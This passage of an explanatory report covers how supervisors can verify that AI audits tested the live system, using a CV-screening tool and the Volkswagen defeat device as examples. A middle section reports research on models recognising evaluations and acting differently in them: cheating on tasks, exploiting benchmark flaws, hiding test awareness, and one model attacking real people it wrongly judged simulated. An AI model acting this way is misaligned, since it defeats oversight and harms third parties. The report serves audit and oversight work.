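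At the employer with the old database, the CV tool can reject a nurse who lists her qualifications on page three even if every part of its installation works as specified.

### Drift

Employers can alter the tool's behaviour without changing the model. They can move the cutoff or switch on a filter. A recruiter might also add an instruction to favour "recent, continuous experience", which would penalise career breaks directly. Another employer might connect a tool that looks applicants up online, and the model could infer an applicant's age from a graduation date she left off her CV.

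If the CV tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, an update to that model can also change the scores, even when the provider's own code stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether certain numbers were prime. The March version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%. Model developers now usually let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but they eventually retire it, and the CV tool's provider then has to switch to another.

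Sometimes the software stays the same but the applicants change. If 5% of applicants have a career break, a three-point penalty for career breaks affects 50 people in every 1,000. After a wave of layoffs, it might affect 150. An auditor who repeated the paired-CV test would find the same three-point penalty and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

### Intent

A provider that chooses what the auditor sees can get a flattering result without falsifying anything. Suppose 40 of the CV tool's 400 employers have switched on the filter for employment gaps. An auditor who picks five employers at random has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of the 40, and one who picks 20 has about an 88% chance. If the provider picks the employers, it can reduce the chance to zero. It may do this innocently, by suggesting the customers it gets on with best.

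A provider could go further and give the auditor a different system from the one in use. Researchers have found ways to detect this from the outside. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared samples of answers from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the models Meta had published. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. A supervisor could use such a test to detect a difference but not to learn its cause, which need not be cheating. A company may compress a model to save money and think the difference too small to mention.

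### The Volkswagen case

The diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015 are the best documented example of a product that passed its test and failed in use. Their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help to form smog, were within the legal limit in the laboratory but above it on the road.

In the official test, a car runs on rollers, following a fixed, published schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the exhaust cleaning properly. Otherwise, it cut the cleaning back. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

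The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, helped uncover this fraud without looking for it. It expected US diesel cars to be clean because American limits were stricter than European ones, and it hoped to use test results to argue for cleaner cars in Europe. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads.

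On the road, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the equipment and the roads didn't explain the Volkswagen results. They published their findings in May 2014 without knowing the cause.

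Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put emissions at up to 40 times the limit, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

The laboratories had measured correctly. An honest second laboratory repeating the same test on the same car would have got the same result, so back-checks like those in Gujarat would not have caught Volkswagen. The ICCT's researchers succeeded because they measured the same gases under different conditions. They could also get hold of the cars easily, whereas an outsider needs an employer's permission to test the CV tool there.

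#### What regulators changed

Within days, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. It didn't say in advance what those tests would be.

The EU had been preparing a road test since 2011, because its researchers had measured diesel cars exceeding the limits on the road. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive in real traffic with portable measuring equipment on board. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. In 2020 the EU cut this to 1.43 times for new models, or about 114 milligrams. The EU allowed the excess partly because portable equipment is less precise and partly because manufacturers wanted more time.

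The EU also introduced checks on cars already in use, which can reveal worn parts and later software changes as well as fraud. Since September 2020, a regulation has required each member state to carry out at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered the year before. A country with three million registrations must therefore do at least 75 tests. That's a small number, but manufacturers can no longer be sure that an approved model won't be tested again. The European Commission can also test vehicles, and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

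The same regulation tightened oversight of technical services, the organisations that test new models for the national authorities and are usually paid by the manufacturer. Authorities must reassess them regularly, and experts from other member states and the Commission can join the assessments. This helps against lax testers, although lax testing wasn't the main problem in the Volkswagen case.

A product can do well only under test conditions without detecting that it is being tested. When Volkswagen updated its European cars to remove the defeat device, the new software cleaned the exhaust fully only at outside temperatures between 15 and 33 °C, a range that covered the laboratory test's 20 to 30 °C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was generally also a prohibited defeat device, since much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for much of the year. A provider could similarly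 tune a CV tool to the auditor's usual test CVs, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but large AI models can often recognise when they are being tested even though nobody designed them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and have measured it in three main ways.

One way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, two of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about whether each transcript was a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC here is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The newest model from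 each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chinese models can also detect tests. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

These scores don't mean that models can recognize real use. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models mistook real coding conversations for tests about half the time. Their answers also depended on which company's model was in the conversation, with all six judging Claude's conversations the most realistic. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted.

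Researchers can instead count how often a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason before answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

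However, an auditor who counts how often a model mentions being tested can wrongly conclude from a drop in mentions that the problem is shrinking. The institute's tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, appear in its system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think tank's explainer, compares the results with those for the previous model. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72%, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

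The third way is to look inside the model, which requires white-box access. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models in which a simple statistical classifier, reading only the model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic also uses internal evidence in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The size and direction of the effect on behaviour matter more to anyone relying on the audit, and cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card shows neither.

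#### Realistic tests help, up to a point

Whether a model recognizes a test depends partly on how artificial the test looks. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in detail and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. When they showed models one of these simulations alongside a transcript of the institute's real work, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

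The simulations designed to tempt models into sabotage remained easier to recognise as tests because the task itself is unusual, however realistic the environment. People seldom ask an AI system to help replace itself in ordinary work, so such a request gives it good reason to suspect a test.

The auditor of the CV tool has an easier job, because scoring CVs is what the tool does all day. He can mix his 200 pairs into a normal week's applications. If he sent them all in one night, in order, even a fairly simple system could detect the pattern.

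### Does recognition change behaviour?

A system often behaves the same way in tests and in use, and when it doesn't, it may behave worse in the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, an AI agent doing a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars polluted less in tests than on the road.

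In experiments by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. A correct description improved the results, and an incorrect one made them worse. The gap between test results and behavior in real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly, though this is only a correlation. A model that takes a safety test for a test of persistence may well continue despite a warning because it thinks the examiner wants it to.

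Some newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's.

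peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the other obvious traps in a larger set, but did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. An auditor who used only the traps would have thought it remarkably honest.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating evaluation awareness as one thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies the aspect measured. Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at the others. Evidence that a model recognises a test therefore doesn't show that it behaves differently outside the test.

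A good result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The decision was defensible, but it left readers without that evaluator's independent opinion.

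A bad audit result is easier to use than a good one. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

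Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can make the same mistake in use.

### Telling the causes apart

An auditor who finds a difference between the audited system and the live one may still not know its cause. If the live CV tool deducts three points for a career break and the audited one didn't, the reason could be an old database, a model update or a version that the provider prepared for the audit.

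If the audited system looks better than the live one at most employers, that may hint at deceit, but accidental gaps also tend to favor the provider, because engineers fix the faults that their own tests reveal and miss the others. If accidents were equally likely to go either way, the chance of the audited system looking better at nine or more of ten employers would be about 1% (11/1,024). Because they tend to favor the provider, the chance is higher. Epic's sepsis model, for example, looked better in the developer's figures than in Michigan, and that alone is no evidence of deceit.

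Version records and change logs are more useful, if the supervisor can get them from someone other than the provider. An employer's log might show that the gap appeared on the day of an update, which would suggest drift. If the audited version never appears in any customer's log, the provider needs to explain why.

An AI model that recognises tests can behave differently in them without its provider knowing, but a developer could also train this behaviour deliberately, so it can be hard to tell whether the difference was intended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave this way, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An evaluator with white-box access could try the same adjustment on a suspect model, whether or not anyone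 had trained it to behave differently in tests.

An innocent explanation is easier to accept than fraud, because an accusation of fraud needs much stronger evidence. Volkswagen benefited from this for more than a year. It blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found little improvement. It checked Volkswagen's explanations against further tests, and none of them fitted the results. Volkswagen confessed only after the regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

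## How can a supervisor tell whether an audit tested the running system?

A supervisor can usually tell from the auditor's file whether anybody ran the system. To judge whether the tests were good, it may have to repeat some of them, query the live system without notice, or give the auditor a system with faults the supervisor already knows about. These checks take more resources than reading a file, so a supervisor with many auditors to watch would probably read many files and use the other checks on only a few audits.

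### Tracing conclusions through the audit file

Suppose an audit report on the CV tool states that CVs with a career break score three points lower on average. The supervisor asks for the test data and gets a spreadsheet with scores for 200 pairs of CVs. Each score should come with a time, the name of the installation, a version identifier and the settings used, including the cutoff and any filters. The supervisor recalculates the gap from the scores, then asks the employer for its log of applications on the day of the test. If the test CVs don't appear there, the auditor probably ran the test somewhere else.

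Other conclusions may be based on a document. If the only evidence that the tool ignores dates is a paragraph in the provider's risk file, the auditor has confirmed what the provider intended. That may be fine, as long as the auditor doesn't report it as a test result.

The supervisor can trace a random sample of the report's conclusions rather than all of them. Suppose a report contains 40 conclusions and four have no evidence behind them. If the supervisor traces ten at random, it has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. With 20, the chance is about 95%. The supervisor should choose the sample after the auditor has handed over the file, so that the auditor can't tidy up the relevant parts first.

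The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes guidelines for auditing model providers. They suggest two more things to look for: whether the audit's scope included the infrastructure on which the system runs in use, and whether an independent auditor verified that the provider had fixed the faults from earlier audits.

A trained person could trace a file in a few days if the auditor kept good records. But a complete file can still describe a test of the wrong thing, such as average scores when employers use cutoffs. Auditors can also invent readings, as many in Gujarat evidently did, so the supervisor has to collect some evidence itself.

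### Watching the auditor and repeating the test

A supervisor can send someone to watch an audit, as accreditation bodies do. The observer sees whether the auditor runs the live tool or a demonstration copy, and who chose the installation to test. Observing takes as many days as the audit, and the auditor will probably be more careful than usual.

A back-check avoids this problem because the auditor has already finished. Suppose the auditor counts a failure whenever the tool rejects the CV with a career break but passes its otherwise identical twin. He reports 10 failures in 500 pairs, or 2%. The supervisor runs 300 new pairs and finds 15 failures, or 5%. To see whether chance could explain the difference, it first pools the two results and calculates the standard error:

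pooled rate = (10 + 15) / (500 + 300) ≈ 0.031

standard error = √(0.031 × 0.969 × (1/500 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.0127

z = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.0127 ≈ 2.4

The two rates are therefore about 2.4 standard errors apart. If the auditor and the supervisor had measured the same underlying failure rate, they would get a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

That difference is enough to open an inquiry but not to punish anyone. A supervisor that back-checks 100 sound audits should expect about two such differences by chance. The provider may also have updated the tool since the audit, or the supervisor may have written CVs for different jobs. Testing another 300 pairs, with the same 5% failure rate, would raise z only to about 2.6, because the auditor's 500 pairs also limit precision.

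Swapping the test cases is more informative. The supervisor can run the auditor's 500 pairs through today's version of the tool. If about 5% now fail, the tool has probably changed. If the rate is still about 2%, the two sets of CVs probably differ, and the supervisor can ask which set looks more like the employer's real applicants. If the provider has kept the audited version, the supervisor can also run its own 300 pairs through that version. The auditor's conduct becomes the likely explanation only if these comparisons rule out the innocent ones.

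A back-check that uses the auditor's method will miss the same problems. A second laboratory running the same emissions test would also have passed Volkswagen's cars. The supervisor should therefore repeat some tests exactly and change the conditions in others, for example by using another employer's cutoff.

### Querying the live system without notice

For an unannounced check, the supervisor sends cases through the live system as an ordinary customer or applicant would. Neither the provider nor the auditor has a chance to prepare. The supervisor first has to decide how many cases it needs. If a share *p* of cases fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent cases is

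1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the numbers are:

| Share of cases that fail | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each test case for the CV tool requires a pair of applications, because a single low score may only reflect a weak CV. To detect a 1% failure rate, the supervisor would therefore have to send 299 pairs, or 598 applications. A small employer would notice hundreds of unfamiliar nurses applying in one week, and a system that can detect tests might also detect these.

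The cases also have to be independent. 299 slightly different copies of one CV are not independent, and neither are 299 pairs sent to one employer if the fault depends on the employer's settings. Suppose one employer in ten has a faulty installation, which fails in 10% of cases. The overall failure rate is 1%, but a supervisor that sends every pair to one employer chosen at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Sending five pairs to each of 60 employers would give it about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Spreading the pairs also makes the test harder to notice.

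This is the most direct evidence of deployed behaviour a supervisor can get without the provider's help. It doesn't show why a case failed, and it works poorly for systems that only an organisation's own staff can use, such as a program that reads chest scans. Ordinary applicants see only the decision, not the score, so the supervisor may need the employer's records to find small differences.

### Giving auditors a system with known defects

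Laboratories routinely take proficiency tests. An organiser sends several laboratories the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers.

A supervisor could do the same with software. It would build a copy of a CV-screening tool with ten planted defects, including a penalty for career breaks, a database that drops the third page of each CV, and a risk file that describes a safeguard the engineers never built. Auditors who rely on documents would have trouble finding most of these defects. The supervisor could give the same copy to every auditor who wants approval, so the cost per auditor would fall as more took the test.

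Ten defects are too few to measure an auditor's skill precisely, though they can identify an auditor who finds none. If an auditor finds six, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. For an auditor who finds nine, it runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. These intervals overlap a good deal, so it would be premature to rank the two publicly. If an auditor found 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%. The supervisor could reach 100 defects by combining tests from a few years, or the results of all the auditors in one firm.

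An auditor could catch every planted defect by reporting a fault in every system, so some of the test systems need to be free of planted defects. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), proposes that auditors publish their detection rate and false alarm rate together or not at all. It describes how the company Certisyn tested its own verification software in 2,940 evaluations of 60 cases with four kinds of fault. The software raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, though its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The software verifies records, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of firms that audit AI.

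Auditors who know they are being tested will try harder, and they may tell colleagues which defects to look for. The supervisor can change the defects each time. It could also have a cooperative company hire the auditor for what looks like an ordinary job, but the auditor's other clients would have to wait while it worked on the fake job.

### Comparing audits with complaints and incidents

Complaints cost little to collect and can help the supervisor decide where to look. Suppose the supervisor receives 30 complaints about the CV tool, and 24 come from people who applied to one employer. If that employer handles 5% of all applicants, the supervisor would expect only one or two complaints from them. It would then have good reason to back-check the audit at that employer first.

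A supervisor can also work backwards from a confirmed fault. If an employer discovers that its database dropped the third page of every CV for a year, the supervisor can open that year's audit file and check which test should have revealed the fault. The audit may have covered only the provider's model, in which case the auditor did the agreed work and the scheme needs a wider scope. Or the auditor may have promised to test the whole installation but used only two-page CVs, which couldn't reveal the fault.

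A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. Rejected applicants rarely know what the software did, and most test calls to New York's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. Complaints can also rise after a news story even if the tool hasn't changed. The supervisor should use complaints to choose which audits to check, not to score auditors.

### Proving that the tested and live versions match

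Version numbers are easy to get wrong or to fake. A hash, a short string that software computes from a file, is more reliable because changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string. The auditor can record the hashes of the model, the provider's code and the settings. If the files in an employer's installation later have the same hashes, they are the same files.

However, if the provider's server reports the hash, the provider can make it report the old hash. Remote attestation makes this much harder. A protected part of the chip measures the code as it loads and signs the result with a key that the provider can't copy. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how an auditor could extend this to a system's actions. Each record carries a signature that only the measured code could have produced, and an outside witness keeps a fingerprint of the log, so the log will no longer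 match if anyone later rewrites an entry.

The supervisor's check has to cover the settings and everything else that loads when the system starts. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safeguards that had the right name and version but silently loaded without most of its rules. If the CV tool sends its questions to another company's general-purpose model, the provider can't compute that model's hash. The supervisor would need the model company's cooperation, or could fall back on comparing the answers statistically.

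Authentic records can also be incomplete. Certisyn keeps a register of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page. The CV tool's old database creates the same problem, since a validly signed log would show that the tool scored a two-page CV but not that the applicant had sent three pages. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, which cases it came from and what the auditor left out.

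Proof of a match also doesn't show that the software behaves the same way in a test and in use. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so their hashes would have matched. Version proofs can replace some repeat tests after an audit when the software and its settings haven't changed, but they can't replace unannounced queries.

### Grading how far to trust an audit

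In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that every audit of an AI agent should carry three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover the auditor's independence, the evidence, and the "substrate", which is the models, tools and hosting that the auditor's own AI shares with the audited system.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI tools share with the system? | What evidence supports the conclusions? |
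|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system | The same model family, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | Someone a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Nothing that learned from data, and independent access to the records | Signed, witnessed records from attested software |

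The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point is enough for someone to get an undeserved pass. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 overall if she relies on the system's own account of what it did.

Auditors increasingly use AI themselves, so it matters whether their tools share technology with the system they are auditing. Suppose the CV tool undervalues career breaks because of something its underlying model learned. If an auditor asks an assistant running on the same model whether the rankings look sensible, it will probably say they do. Adding more assistants helps less than their number suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families made such similar mistakes that together they were about as informative as two independent judges.

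#### Two audits of the CV tool

The two audits described at the beginning, one of documents and one of a live installation, would get very different grades. Both auditors would still get a 2 for independence, because in each case the provider pays an outside firm.

The auditor who reads documents bases her conclusions on the risk file, which the provider wrote and could change at any time. Under the proposal's rules, a document like this gets 0 for evidence, and even the complaints log would get only 1. If she also summarised the documents with an assistant that runs on the CV tool's model, she would get 0 for substrate, but her overall grade is 0 either way.

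The auditor who sends paired CVs calculates the gap with simple arithmetic that anyone can repeat, and he records the scores himself at the employer, so he could get 3 for substrate. But if the provider refuses to reveal which model the tool uses, the rules cap this grade at 1. If he signs his records and deposits their fingerprints with an outside witness on the day of the test, he gets 2 for evidence. With full disclosure, his grades are 2, 3 and 2, and his overall grade is 2. If he had relied on the provider's logs, his overall grade would be 1.

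The proposal doesn't quite fit this example, because Ghanem and Al-Bander designed it for agents that plan and act with little supervision. They write that a program that scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit. The grades would fit better if the tool looked applicants up online and sent out rejections by itself.

#### What the grades leave out

An auditor could score 2 for evidence without running the tool, by signing every page of the risk file and having an outside witness log it. Ghanem and Al-Bander recognise that a high grade is of little use if the audit is badly designed. A supervisor would need to record separately whether the auditor tested the live system.

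There is also no experimental evidence yet that audits with higher grades are better. In the paper's main example, an internal audit that uses the same model family as the audited agent and relies on the provider's logs reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, and other plausible assumptions give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%. In the same mathematical model, some audits with an overall grade of 1 find more faults than some with a 2, so readers should look at all three grades, not just the lowest.

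Even so, the grades draw attention to shared technology and to whether someone could have altered the evidence, which existing rules mostly ignore. New York's hiring law and the standard for AI management system certifiers address the auditor's independence but cover neither of these. CDT (2025) uses a simpler scale of low, medium and high independence and points out that each level has its uses. A company's own staff can get deep access, while highly independent assessors can choose what to investigate and describe. A supervisor could start with that scale and add a line on whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

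### When to test again

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells AI customer service agents. Fieldguide, which holds the certificate, says the tests target the deployed system rather than a policy describing it. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, joined AIUC in offering a combined certification, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

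With a yearly audit, the average wait between a fault and the next test is six months. Quarterly tests would cut it to six weeks, but the CV tool's provider would still issue about four releases between tests.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories for its certificate. If the testers divided them evenly, each category had about 417 tests, enough for a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure from a fault that affects 1% of independent cases. But most of these tests are attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a 1% failure rate among them doesn't mean that 1% of ordinary calls go wrong.

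AIUC's several roles are a weakness. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm authorised to work with the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks: AIUC looks for gaps, helps the client close them and tests the system "in production", and then the full audit follows. Schellman collects the audit evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. So the company that helped fix the agent also tests it, which accreditation rules for certifiers of management systems would not allow. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports criticism that AIUC is also the insurer. Insurance could make AIUC stricter, since it would have to pay for failures, but it also gives AIUC a reason to want more certified customers. A supervisor could resolve much of this by having someone else repeat a sample of the quarterly tests.

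#### Events that should trigger a new test

A calendar alone isn't enough, because a major change can come the day after a test. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026), part of an American framework for AI in criminal justice, calls for a yearly reassessment of systems with substantial risk, and an immediate full one after any of five kinds of event. Applied to the CV tool, these might be:

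- **A change to the system itself.** The provider moves the tool to a new general-purpose model.
- **A new use or new people.** A hospital starts using a tool for office jobs to hire nurses.
- **Signs of poor performance.** Scores drop suddenly, or the tool makes the same mistake repeatedly.
- **Concerns about rights.** A recruiter notices that hardly anyone over 55 gets an interview.
- **A change in the surroundings.** A new law prohibits employers from penalising career breaks.

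A strict reading of the first trigger could require a full audit every three weeks. A cheaper approach is to run 200 pairs of CVs through each release and order a full audit only if the gap differs too much from the last audited result. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about one point, so with 17 releases a year, a two-point threshold would cause nearly one false alarm a year. A three-point threshold would cause one in about 20 years, but would often miss a real change of two points.

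The provider could reduce the noise by using the same 200 pairs every time. But its engineers might then tune the tool to those CVs, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping half the pairs and replacing the rest is a reasonable compromise.

Someone also has to notice when a change calls for another audit. The provider knows about updates and employers know about new uses, but neither is keen to pay for another audit. An employer's installation could automatically notify the auditor whenever the hash of the model or the settings changes.

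### Legal access, privacy and trade secrets

The authority that supervises auditors often can't test the systems they audit. In the EU, the notifying authority can obtain a notified body's file, but the power to test products without notice belongs to market surveillance authorities, so the two kinds of authority would need to plan back-checks together. California's agency can obtain information to investigate a registered auditor, but it's unclear whether this power would let the agency run the CV tool at an employer.

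Contracts can fill part of this gap. An audit scheme could refuse a certificate unless the provider and a sample of its customers agree to back-checks, some without notice. The Council on Criminal Justice advises public agencies to negotiate monitoring duties into supplier contracts, and at least to discuss how they will handle reassessments and data access.

Outside testers also need legal protection. NTIA lists copyright and contract claims among the main risks for researchers who examine AI systems. If the CV tool's terms of use prohibit automated queries, a university hired to do a back-check might refuse the job. The supervisor could have its own staff do the test or get the provider to waive such claims in advance.

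Fake applications take up recruiters' time, and one might displace a real applicant from the interview list. The supervisor should withdraw each one as soon as it has the result. It should also tell the employer afterwards which records to delete, so that they don't distort the employer's statistics.

Testing with invented applicants avoids most privacy problems. Tests on real CVs better show how the tool treats actual applicants, but the supervisor doesn't always need copies of the CVs. The employer could calculate pass rates on its own computers while an inspector watches, and hand over only the totals. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that better evidence can mean less privacy, because records that nobody can alter tend to last. They suggest protecting only the records that a conclusion depends on from alteration.

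Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than providers sometimes suggest. A supervisor that repeats a paired-CV test sees the CVs and the scores, which every employer sees too. A hash of the model doesn't reveal how it works. Secrecy becomes a serious issue when the supervisor needs the model's weights or source code. In workshops with government, civil society and AI companies, the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) developed a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access to the most advanced models. A provider can reasonably object to a back-check by a rival's consultancy arm, so universities might be a better choice. Engineering colleges did the back-checks in Gujarat.

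### The supervisor's own skills

A supervisor doesn't need to be as large as the industry it supervises. Suppose auditors carry out 100 audits of hiring tools a year. The supervisor traces 20 files at three days each, repeats part of ten audits at ten days each, and queries ten live systems at six days each. This takes 220 working days, or about one person working full-time for a year. Building systems with planted defects would take more time, especially in the first year.

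One person is unlikely to have all the skills needed. The supervisor needs someone who can read software logs and verify hashes, a statistician who can tell a suspicious difference from noise, and someone who knows how employers really use CV tools. It could share specialists with other regulators or hire them by the day. New York's agency could have consulted the city's technology office when it reviewed bias audits but didn't, so the supervisor should make consulting specialists part of its normal procedure.

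The supervisor should also let others check its work, because a back-check with badly written CVs could make an honest auditor lose its approval. Before acting on a result, the supervisor could send the auditor the cases and scores, give it two weeks to respond, and have a different team run the test again. The supervisor can also take its own proficiency test and publish the result.

### What an audit report must state

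Readers need to know who did an assessment, what it examined and what it left out, as Desai argues. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a report template to go with a method that rates both how an organisation built its system and how good the results are. For a supervisor to be able to check an audit, the report or a confidential annex would have to state:

- who carried out the audit, what qualifies them, who chose and paid them, and what other business they have with the provider
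- which named person signed the opinion and had the authority to withhold it
- the exact system, including the version, the underlying model, the settings, the filters and any connected tools or databases
- which installations the auditor tested, who selected them, and on what dates
- for each conclusion, whether the auditor tested the live system, tested a copy, or relied on documents and interviews
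- for each test, the number of cases, how the auditor chose them, what counted as a failure, how many failed and how uncertain the result is
- everything within the agreed scope that the auditor didn't examine, any access the provider refused, and any records that were incomplete
- who could have altered the evidence before the auditor saw it
- which AI tools the auditor used, and what they share with the audited system
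- the auditor's detection and false alarm rates from proficiency tests, if it has taken any
- when the conclusions expire, and which changes or incidents end their validity sooner
- where the test cases, raw results and audited version are stored, for how long, and who may use them to repeat the work
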